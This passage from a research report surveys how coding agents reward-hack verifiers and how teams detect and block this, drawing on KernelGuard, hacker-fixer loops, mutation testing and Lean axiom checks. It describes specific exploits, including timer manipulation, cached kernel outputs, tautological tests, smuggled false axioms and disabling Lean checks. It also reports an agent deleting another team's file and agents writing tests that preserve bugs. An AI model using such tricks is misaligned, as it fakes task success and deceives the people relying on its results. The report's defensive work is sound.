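The latest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes its reward hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus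 5.5 were both at 4.1 percent and Grok 4.7 was at 50.9 percent.

The spread between models affects how useful a detector's flags are. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs, whichever model it checks. Its precision would then depend only on how often the model hacks:

| Model | Runs with hacking (%) | Precision of the detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
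| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | 97 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 13 |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the detector would raise about seven false alarms for each hack it caught. If a team moves to a better-behaved model but keeps its old rules, it should therefore expect a larger share of the flags to be wrong. If it also penalises flagged work automatically, most of the penalties will fall on runs that contain no hack.

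A low rate in Gray Swan's test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The test covers more than gaming in code. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Models may also cheat more on harder tasks, as Gui found. *EvilGenie* later added models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its results show hacking declining over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but no significant trend overall. Gabor and colleagues caution that the decline may only mean newer models can solve those problems honestly and now hack on harder ones.

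## Can rules be kept effective by updating them?

Rules take little compute to run but cover only the tricks their authors knew about, while an LLM judge can recognise new ones using more compute. An obvious plan is to have a judge or a human reviewer find each new trick once, then add a rule that blocks it everywhere.

Updating the rules can keep them effective only if agents run out of new tricks or find them more slowly than the team can write rules. The best evidence comes from a live programming contest and from experiments in which one agent attacks a verifier and another repairs it.

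### Turning a judge's findings into rules

*KernelBot* is an open online platform for competitions in writing fast GPU kernels. Its evaluation code is public, so participants and their coding agents can study how the platform scores submissions. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report that several kinds of exploit got past the original verifier. Some manipulated the timer, and some produced scores that no real hardware could achieve.

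KernelGuard, the defence that Baslak and colleagues added, starts with static rules written by experts, then compares each result with a physical limit. Suppose a GPU can move at most 5 terabytes per second from memory. A kernel that has to read 10 gigabytes then needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a recorded time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong, however the code is written. The researchers set these limits conservatively to avoid rejecting legitimate kernels, so a cheat with a plausible time still passes.

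The last part is a tool-using LLM judge that looks for cheating the other checks missed. When the judge is highly confident in a finding, the finding becomes a new rule. The next submission with the same trick then fails without a call to the judge, and anyone can read the rule that rejected it.

A rule based on a mistaken finding repeats the mistake on every matching submission. A team can guard against this by testing new rules on old cases. The public Python package *KernelGuard* can check its rules against human-reviewed submissions and compare old and new versions of the detector. It also has a stricter profile, meant for review, that catches more cheating.

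Other kernel projects collect new tricks in similar ways. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists a system called CAKE whose verifier rules came from earlier failures. Tehrani and colleagues gave their judge an "unknown" label, which separates new tricks from those the team already knows and could also be a source of new rules.

### A ninefold fall in detected hacks

Baslak and colleagues deployed KernelGuard during three competitions for AMD hardware, in which participants made 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Hacks fell from 3.45 percent of submissions before the deployment (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37 percent afterwards (152 of 40,998).

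This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The participants, the problems or the stage of the competitions could have changed at the same time. Submissions also aren't independent, because an agent can submit the same hack hundreds of times. Much of the fall could have happened because a few persistent cheats left.

The measured rate would also fall if participants switched to tricks that neither the rules nor the judge could identify. At the old rate, the later period would have contained about 1,410 hacks, so about 1,260 unrecognised ones, or about 3 percent of the later submissions counted as clean, would cancel the improvement. If hacks were that common, a careful review of 100 of those submissions, chosen at random, would very probably find some.

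The judge checks for tricks that aren't on the list, so the count is more informative than a rule's own flag rate. The fall in the count is therefore decent evidence that KernelGuard suppressed the tricks on the list, but weaker evidence that cheating fell ninefold.

### A loop of attack and repair

A team can have an agent look for weaknesses in a benchmark before participants exploit them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many weaknesses there were. They gave three models 1,968 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks and told them to pass each verifier without doing the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent, without being able to read the verifier's source code.

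A later paper by an overlapping team gives 409 of 1,860, or 22 percent, for what appears to be the same audit. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, so the discrepancy seems to come from how the tasks were counted.

Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a process that only looked like the display, or by replacing the program that reports the screen sizes. A rule against one of these exploits would not block the other two.

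Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the search after every repair. Their loop has three roles:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and tells the fixer why.

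The solver is there because a fixer could otherwise block every attack by rejecting everything. Letting a weak hacker read the verifier's source helps it cover more attacks, as does letting fixers share repairs across tasks. The repairs include static rules, run-time checks and changes to how the verifier runs the code, so the results apply only indirectly to a detector made of static rules.

Gemini 3 Flash acted as both the hacker and the fixer, and stronger models tested the result without seeing the source. On a matrix multiplication task from KernelBench, the fixes reduced the attack success rate from 76 percent to 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to 0 for Claude Opus 4.7. In attacks where the researchers had told Gemini 3.1 Pro how publicly known exploits worked, the fixes reduced its success rate from 62 percent to 0.

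On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark, the success rate of unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39 to 17 percent, and that of attacks based on known exploits fell from 50 to 39 percent. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. In one task, which required debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different but reasonable method.

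### When a repair rejects honest work

The KernelBench experiment shows that a zero attack rate can be very misleading. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions recommended it. The fixers blocked the function along with the exploits, and the loop did not detect the mistake. The final verifier stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution by the two stronger models.

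The researchers showed the fixer some of the rejected honest solutions and had it relax the rules responsible. The final verifier then accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 percent of Claude's, and still stopped every test attack. But relaxing a version from the fifth round in the same way raised the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks from 0 to 61 percent, apparently because that version had been secure only by rejecting nearly everything.

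Sharing repairs allowed an overly broad one to spread. In the eleventh round, a fixer's test showed that the shared defences broke an honest solution, so the fixer narrowed them. Two rounds later, the overly broad version from the shared collection had overwritten the correction. A shared rule can block honest work as well as tricks wherever it applies, so it needs to be tested on a shared set of honest solutions.

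### Do the repairs hold against stronger agents?

The main question in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is whether a fixed defence still works against more capable models, and the paper is the closest test of this so far. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, attacked and repaired the verifiers for 102 Terminal Bench tasks over at most 15 rounds. The researchers then froze the verifiers and gave three stronger models three attempts at each task.

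Before the first round, the researchers separated the verifier from the agent's workspace. The verifier ran in a fresh environment and received only the files the task asked the agent to produce. They also checked repairs more strictly than in the earlier study. A reviewer looked for weakened tests, known honest solutions still had to pass, and a new solver had to complete the task without help.

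The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening. "Known exploits" means the attacker received descriptions of publicly reported tricks, and "source" means it could read the verifier's code.

| Model | Honest attempts | Unaided attacks | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 |
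| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 79.1 | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 |

Repairs found with a weaker model clearly gave some protection against stronger ones and did almost no harm to honest work. They cost only an estimated $1.45 per task, not counting some of the judging and review. But an attacker that could read the hardened verifier still succeeded in 40 to 63 percent of attempts.

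The relevant column depends on whether the agent can read the verifier. A model in training usually can't, so the unaided attacks are closer to its situation. However, it gets far more than three attempts, and each reward provides some information about what passes. In a contest like KernelBot, where the evaluation code is public, the last column is more relevant.

Opus 5's unaided successes were concentrated in a few tasks. It succeeded in 12.1 percent of attempts and at least once on 18 of the 102 tasks. If every task had been equally vulnerable, three attempts at each would have produced a success on about 33. A team could redesign or drop the vulnerable tasks instead of patching them further.

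More rounds continued to help, but by less each time. With access to the source, Opus 5 succeeded in 96.1 percent of attempts after the separation, 76.8 percent after two rounds, 72.9 after five, 67.0 after ten and 63.1 after fifteen. Rounds six to ten removed 5.9 points, and rounds eleven to fifteen removed 3.9. If the gains kept shrinking at that pace, the rate would level off at about 55 percent. This forecast rests on only two differences, but nothing in the figures suggests that the rate would fall to zero.

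Repeating the search mattered more than the number of attacks it collected. For comparison, the researchers gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier, then made a single repair with the same checks on honest work. Opus 5 with access to the source still succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts.

A task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy shows why. The hacker first disabled a comparison function from another library that the tests used. The fixer wrote a separate one, and the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then moved the comparisons into the tests, and the hacker turned to fabricating answers and skipping tests. Some of these attacks targeted code that didn't exist when the loop began, so no initial collection of attacks could have included them. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the loop's verifier but succeeded in all three against the single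 repair.

After hardening with GPT-5.6 Terra, unaided attacks by the three stronger models succeeded on between 0 and 1.9 percent of 53 KernelBench tasks, but Opus 5 with access to the source still succeeded on 81.1 percent. The zero success rates in the earlier study came from attackers that couldn't read the source. The two studies used different verifiers and models, but a zero against such attackers evidently doesn't mean that no exploits remain.

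The models also differed only modestly in capability, since all of them were available in 2026. A model several generations ahead of Luna may find weaknesses that Luna and the three test models would miss.

### Screening at the scale of a training run

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a similar cycle before a large reinforcement learning run. The developers had seen earlier models recover published fixes, so they removed later commits, build logs and other traces of the solution from each coding environment. An agent then searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits and found many that the developers had never seen in training and that their cleanup didn't cover.

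They closed those routes and ran the agent again, repeating this each time it found more, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. This result is more encouraging than the one on Terminal Bench, but it holds only for that agent and the effort it made. The developers kept auditing the model's work throughout training because they expected it to find more shortcuts as it changed.

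During training, a language model grader set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on an outside or leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent. As with KernelGuard, this figure would exclude hacks that the detector couldn't recognise.

Scale makes screening harder. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so a trick with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt turns up about once every 40 steps. A screening agent that makes a few attempts per environment will almost certainly miss a trick that rare, but training can reinforce it once it appears.

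### Patching a rule or removing the opportunity

A team can respond to a trick by forbidding it or by changing the environment so that the trick no longer works. Zeng and colleagues tested these responses separately and together, with Opus 5 as the attacker. Separating the verifier removes a class of opportunities, while the loop mostly patches individual weaknesses. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

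| Defence | Unaided | With known exploits | With source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separation only | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Loop only | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Both | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

The known exploits mostly replaced programs that the verifier would later use. Running the verifier on a separate machine from the agent made these attacks largely irrelevant. Without this separation, 82 percent of the exploits still worked after up to fifteen rounds of patching. Patching and separation did about equally well against unaided attacks, but neither helped much on its own when the attacker could read the source.

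*MiMo-V2.6* lists several ways agents obtained leaked solutions: installing a newer release of the library under repair, downloading a corrected file, copying the whole updated project, or reading the discussion of the original fix. A deny-list would need a rule for each of these and for every command that does the same thing. Cutting off the network blocks them all, as long as no copy of the answer remains on the machine.

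Removing an opportunity to cheat can also remove something honest agents need. NIST, the US standards agency, once ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages their tasks required, but this also let them look up later versions of the code. Xiaomi's developers avoided this problem by storing the required packages on each machine before disconnecting it from the internet.

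Some opportunities to cheat can't be moved outside the agent's reach. For example, the verifier has to run a GPU kernel to time it. In one KernelBench task, the hacker's kernel gave correct answers when the verifier checked them and did almost no work when the verifier timed it. The fixer then checked the answer on every timed run. Because the input never changed, the next kernel computed the answer once and returned the saved copy each time. The fixer then supplied a new input for every run. New inputs make a saved answer wrong however it is stored, whereas a static rule against saved answers would have to recognise every way of storing one.

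*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* combines both approaches. Its syntax-tree check rejects code that defines no kernel, leaves all the work to existing libraries, alters the timer or evaluator, changes its inputs, or moves work to where the timer doesn't measure it. Other defences don't depend on recognising the trick. The harness restores the standard numerical settings before timing the reference, so a submission can't gain by slowing the reference. The researchers excluded three problems whose output should always be zero or nearly zero, because a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. They also told the agents not to cheat, but didn't count the instruction as enforcement.

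Static rules also work only on readable code. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, reports submissions containing precompiled machine code, which source review can't check. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for a different kind of AI chip, applies a policy and manual review to compiled files. It also restricts submissions that split work across several queues until it can observe those queues reliably, even though an honest programmer might split work this way for speed.

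### When the cycle should end

The rate at which new weaknesses appear helps explain why some of these efforts seem to finish and others don't. Suppose a verifier has ten weaknesses an attacker could find, and each round of updates closes one. If repairs and other changes create an average of 0.2 new weaknesses per round, none are left after about 13 rounds. If they create 0.8, it takes about 50 rounds. If they create one or more, the total never falls.

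The cycle should therefore converge when there are few routes to an undeserved reward, the environment is closed and each repair removes a whole route. KernelBench comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for attackers without the source, because its tasks share one evaluator and a repair for one task usually works for the others. The file comparison in Countdown-Code and the deletion check in *Fixed or Deleted?* also each cover a whole route.

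Rule updates are unlikely to converge when each rule blocks one way of writing a trick and an agent can easily write another. The same is true if the team keeps adding tools, tasks or network access, since each addition can allow new exploits. Even an unchanged environment can effectively gain weaknesses when a stronger model arrives, because the new model can use tricks that were too difficult for the old one.

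Some weaknesses can't be patched in the verifier. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the task's environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation setup.

Failing to find an exploit is also weak evidence that the cycle has ended. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit on each attempt, three independent attempts will all fail 73 percent of the time. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker couldn't read the source and fixers didn't share repairs. The loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found no more exploits, but Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was still 61 percent, the same as before any repair. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected KernelBench's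 speed baseline and added hidden tests, but an audit by two LLM judges still led to six confirmed hacks.

Zhong and colleagues suggest updating the hacker as models improve. They expect a hacker from the same generation as the agent under test to find many of the same tricks, because both models learned from similar data. A team would then need to audit its rules again whenever it adopts a stronger model, even if the rules passed their last audit and nobody has changed the environment.

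## When does a detector have to examine behaviour?

Updating a rule set does little against gaming that has no fixed form in the text. A verifier can instead check what the code does. For tests, the established method is mutation testing, which counts how many planted faults make the tests fail. Once the agent has fixed the delivery function, it reads:

```python
def delivery_cost(total):
    if total >= 50:
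        return 0
    return 5
```

The table shows ten faults that a tool could plant in the code, one at a time. It also includes the three toy tests and a test whose only assertion is `shop.delivery_cost(60) == 0`.

| Planted fault | Honest test | Assertion about 60 only | Tautological test | Self-mocking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
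| `>=` becomes `==` | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| `50` becomes `51` | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `50` becomes `49` | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `return 5` disappears | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The condition is always true | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
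| The condition is always false | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The honest test catches nine of the faulty versions. It misses the one that gives free shipping only to orders of exactly 50, because it doesn't include a larger order. The assertion about an order of 60 catches that fault and three others.

The tautological and self-mocking tests pass whatever the function returns, so they catch nothing. Rewording them doesn't change this, so the team can detect them by examining behaviour, even if it hasn't seen the trick before.

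A planted fault that crashes the function can make a useless test look better than it is. The tautological test calls the function, so the crash would make it fail. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, call this an incidental kill and give no credit for it, because no assertion detected the change.

### What a mutation score measures

Programmers call each faulty version a mutant, and a test kills a mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, so the honest test scores 90 percent. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a much weaker measure because it ignores the assertions. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports test suites with 100 percent coverage and a mutation score of 4 percent.

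Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` makes no difference if every order comes to a whole number. If an order can come to 49.50, the same change is a real fault, and the honest test misses it. No procedure recognises every equivalent mutant, for the same reason that no detector is right about every program. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, and a strict threshold will reject some good tests.

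The main practical obstacle to mutation testing is running time, because the tests have to run again for each mutant. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 96,790 mutants of code that agents had changed across 271 tasks, or about 357 per task, with up to four sets of tests for each mutant. If each run took ten seconds, running one set of tests on every mutant would take about an hour per task on a single machine.

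Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, and had three coding agents write new ones. To limit computation, they planted at most 120 faults per project. They also used a check that takes less computation, which replaces the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful and then runs the tests once. In Python, the stub returns `None`. The honest delivery test fails on such a stub, while the tautological and self-mocking tests pass.

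| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score (%) | Tests that pass on stubs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 13.5 |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 77.6 | 12.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4 | 8.1 |
| People | 62.5 | 10.7 |

Claude Code's tests had the highest mutation score and also the largest share that passed on stubs. This is possible because the score describes the whole suite, and one good test is enough to kill a mutant, however many useless tests accompany it. A verifier has to check each test separately to find the useless ones.

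A test that passes on a stub doesn't prove gaming. A legitimate test that checks whether a search returns `None` for an unknown customer will also pass if every function is a stub that returns `None`. On average, the agents wrote such tests about as often as people did.

Scores also depend heavily on which faults the tool plants. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had agents write tests for 165 applications from a written specification, without seeing the code. Each mutant broke a single requirement and was kept only if a reference test killed it, which excludes equivalent mutants. The best agent, which also used Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5 percent of the mutants, although 96.1 percent of its tests passed on the correct program. Its tests often left out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

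An overall score can hide where tests have gaps. Shi and colleagues examined 14,320 model-written tests for 895 complex Java functions and emptied the error handlers in those functions one at a time. The tests detected only 10 percent of these changes. A standard mutation tool put the detection rate for error handlers at 45 percent, but it had planted faults in fewer than half of the handlers.

General-purpose mutation tools may also undervalue good mocks. In the card-payment example, only an assertion about the mock could catch the extra request, and Ning and colleagues point out that these tools don't specifically target such interactions.

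### When the tested code is wrong

Mutation testing takes the current code as correct. Suppose an agent leaves the bug in the delivery function and writes a test to match:

```python
def test_free_delivery():
    assert shop.delivery_cost(50) == 5
    assert shop.delivery_cost(51) == 0
```

This test passes on the buggy function. If a tool then plants the same ten faults in that function, swapping `>` and `>=` where needed, the test kills all ten. A test that requires the buggy behaviour therefore scores higher than the honest test did on the corrected function.

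Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied 101,123 model-written tests for Java methods with known bugs. They found mutation scores informative for comparing models when the code could be assumed correct. They consider mutation testing inapplicable when the code may contain the bug the tests should expose, because it starts from passing tests, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

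Agents sometimes write tests that let a fault pass. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs by Codex and found weak or misdirected assertions in the final tests of 11.1 percent of them. In some of these runs, the agent recognised that the behaviour was wrong but still wrote an assertion that preserved it. For a bug fix, the team can prevent this by also requiring the new test to fail on the old code.

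### Comparing a fix with a trusted solution

Mutation testing evaluates the tests, but a verifier can also evaluate the fix itself. It can run the fix and a solution the team already trusts on the same inputs, then compare the results. If an agent has hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, the two programs will agree on those tests' inputs and differ on others.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) uses this comparison to measure how many coding tasks would reward a wrong answer. Rajan defines an exploit as a patch, or code change, that passes the task's tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. A task is hackable if it accepts at least one exploit.

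For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model acting as attacker read the issue, the tests a patch had to pass and the beginning of the reference fix. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches against the tests and discarded any that merely copied the reference fix. Another model wrote 6 to 12 inputs for each remaining task, and Rajan compared each patch's results on those inputs with the reference fix's results.

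The study's first version reported 14 hackable tasks. The comparison showed that the attacker had actually solved three of them, because the only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivially reworded copy. The table gives the corrected results, along with those for other datasets.

| Dataset | Attacker | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
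| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% on average over three runs |
| R2E-Gym | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 to 4 of 16 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 67 (1.5%) |

R2E-Gym is a training set for coding agents. Its result is a range because Rajan couldn't determine whether the patches for two tasks reproduced the reference fix. The last four rows use a stricter criterion, under which a passing patch counts only if it fails an additional test that the reference fix passes. They also come from a different attack procedure, so they aren't directly comparable with the SWE-bench Verified figures.

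A hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. On the same tasks, using a stronger model raised the rate from 22.4 to 57.8 percent. The rate also depends on whether the attacker is shown part of the reference fix. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0 percent of tasks without seeing any of the fix, a condition closer to that of a model in training.

A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the two rates for SWE-bench Verified to 8.2 and 21.8 percent. Rajan made the same comparison on 873 agent runs that had passed their tests, taken from the public training set SWE-smith. In 169 of them, the patch differed from the reference on an input from the issue. A language model judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless differences were in ordering or formatting.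 Automatically rejecting every patch that differed would therefore have produced more false alarms than correct rejections.

### What a proof depends on

Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, are an unusually clear example of the difference between reading text and checking meaning. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small trusted core called the kernel verifies each proof. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder `sorry`, and the project will still build. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished Lean proofs, therefore doesn't accept a successful build as evidence that a proof is complete.

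A detector could search the text of a proof for `sorry`. In this toy example, the theorems are in separate files, and the agent submits the second:

```lean
theorem step : 1 + 1 = 3 := sorry

theorem result : 1 + 1 = 3 := step
```

The proof of `result` contains no placeholder, so the search finds nothing. Searching every file would find the gap, but it would also flag comments and unfinished theorems that `result` never uses.

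The command `#print axioms result` lists every assumption the proof depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. Here the list contains `sorryAx`, the assumption that the placeholder uses. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends this check and identifies three standard assumptions as harmless. Any other entry means that the proof is incomplete or relies on an extra assumption.

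The check also catches disguised gaps in a proof. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, gives an example of a proof that introduces a false assumption through a newly defined command with a reassuring name. The proof compiles, but the checker rejects it because the assumption isn't one of the three standard ones.

Neither the text search nor the list of assumptions shows that a theorem matches its author's intent. Suppose someone proves that the delivery function charges nothing for any order over 50. A complete proof that uses only standard assumptions passes both checks, but the theorem is also true of the buggy function, which charges for an order of exactly 50.

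Real benchmarks contain many faulty statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 398 defects that a machine could confirm, found by scanning about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. For example, some theorems have a counterexample, and others have conditions that contradict each other, so any conclusion follows. Other statements had lost a condition from the original problem. Ordinary-looking arithmetic can also make a translation wrong, since 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

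*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example of a proof that looked nearly finished in its text but wasn't. Agents wrote the proof, in quantum complexity theory, which eventually ran to 126,367 lines of Lean. On 29 April, the project contained only one explicit `sorry`, yet 114 of its 283 target definitions and theorems were still unfinished. Agents had often made a theorem compile by assuming the difficult step as one of its conditions. Listing the axioms wouldn't expose this, because a condition in a theorem isn't an axiom.

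The team required agents to restore the intended statements. This raised the number of placeholders from one to ten, and then it fell to zero. The completed proof uses only the standard assumptions. A human expert also compared its main statements with the published mathematics, which checking the proof alone could not do.

### Behavioural checks have gaps too

Running code tests it only on the inputs that someone chose, and the result depends on how the verifier compares outputs. Wafer, which develops agents for GPU programming, gives a first-hand account of how such a test failed in its *Case Study* (2026). Its agent combined three operations in one kernel, which appeared to run 104 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The last operation was a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.

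The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the GPU allowed, and part of the kernel read whatever was in memory. The software version Wafer used didn't report the error, so the kernel returned meaningless output very quickly.

The output passed the correctness test because the test allowed an error of 0.001 in each number. The correct values were 16,384 shares adding up to 1, so a typical share was about 0.00006. The permitted error was about 16 times as large, so an output of all zeros would probably have passed too.

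Wafer's engineers noticed the problem because the kernel was implausibly fast. It still passed when they reran their existing defences, which ran each kernel several times to compare timings but discarded the outputs. The engineers added a determinism check, which requires repeated runs on the same input to produce exactly the same output. The faulty kernel fails this check because the contents of the memory change between runs.

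The new check catches meaningless output only if the output varies, so a kernel that always returned zeros would pass. The check may also reject correct kernels that add numbers in a varying order, since rounding can then change the last digits. A tolerance that scales with the size of the correct values would address the original weakness more directly. Wafer describes the episode as reward hacking, though from the account it seems more like a bug that earned an undeserved score.

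Proof checking avoids the problem of sampled inputs, because a theorem can cover every input at once, but it still depends on the checking software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that could make a proof appear accepted without the usual verification. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. One of the two exploits Rajan found on Terminal-Bench 4.1 was a Lean proof that disabled part of the kernel's checking.

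*verify_proof*, Axiom Math's documentation for the checker in AXLE, warns that the tool trusts the Lean environment and that a creative adversary can exploit this. For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends comparator, which builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it again with the kernel outside that environment, and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

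### When a rule is enough

A rule is enough if the forbidden thing can be identified from text alone. When agents may not edit the tests, comparing the test files before and after shows exactly whether they did, as in Countdown-Code. A team can also make such edits irrelevant by restoring the original files, and *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* resets the test files before running its held-out tests.

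*LLM2Cert* (2026), in which language models write proofs for Lean to check, applies the same idea to the theorem. Its verifier stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the statement and rejects a proof if the hash changes. This prevents the kind of cheating that *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports, where a model replaces a theorem with a trivial one of the same name. The verifier doesn't have to judge whether a new statement is easier, because it forbids all changes. However, the definitions behind the statement need protection too. AXLE includes a case where the theorem looks unchanged but a symbol in it has a new meaning, which comparing the text would miss.

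A simple rule is also reliable when the text it looks for doesn't change. Shi and colleagues found that 1,073 of their 14,320 outputs were placeholders containing only an assertion that true is true. Panta, a test-writing tool, writes this placeholder in a standard form when it fails to produce a real test. A rule that checked for the placeholder's marker and a small file size was enough to remove them, because nothing was rewording the placeholder to avoid the rule.

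A rule can also be enough if it is an allow-list and everything it permits is safe. An allow-list raises a false alarm for any honest method its author didn't anticipate, but these errors are usually easier to discover than the unanticipated tricks a deny-list misses. People complain when their honest work fails, while an agent that benefits from a miss has no reason to report it.

Lean's three standard assumptions work well as an allow-list because most mathematics needs no others. However, some proofs rely on compiled code to do a long calculation, and Lean records this as an additional assumption. A verifier that permits only the standard three will reject honest proofs of this kind, including some that Lean's documentation describes as generally trustworthy.

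Restricting the language is harder in Python. A rule banning all mocks would block the useful test of card payments. An allow-list could instead name what a test may replace, such as the bank, the database and the clock, so that tests couldn't replace the delivery function. The rule would also have to cover Python's other ways of replacing a function. The list could also go in the files that instruct coding agents, where Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocking.

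Finally, a rule is enough if a miss does little harm. Lu and colleagues wrote a scanner that searched for names associated with unproved assumptions. At first it only reported what it found, and reviewers could still catch whatever it missed. The team later accepted only changes that passed the scan. The number of flagged definitions and theorems fell from 63 on 6 May to zero by 11 May and stayed there. Agents could in principle have achieved this by renaming things, so the count alone is weak evidence that they had done the missing work. The later list of assumptions and the expert's review are much stronger evidence.

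### When a rule is not enough

A detector has to examine behaviour when the property it checks concerns what the code does. In R2E-Gym's training data, one wrong fix set a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, for every subdomain of a site, even though the user had chosen an option meant to prevent that. Code that sets a cookie is ordinary, and its form doesn't show that it ignores the option, but running the program with that option selected does. The same applies to a patch that Rajan's attacker wrote for SWE-bench Pro V2. The patch was supposed to reject unsafe arguments but rejected only the two that appeared in the tests.

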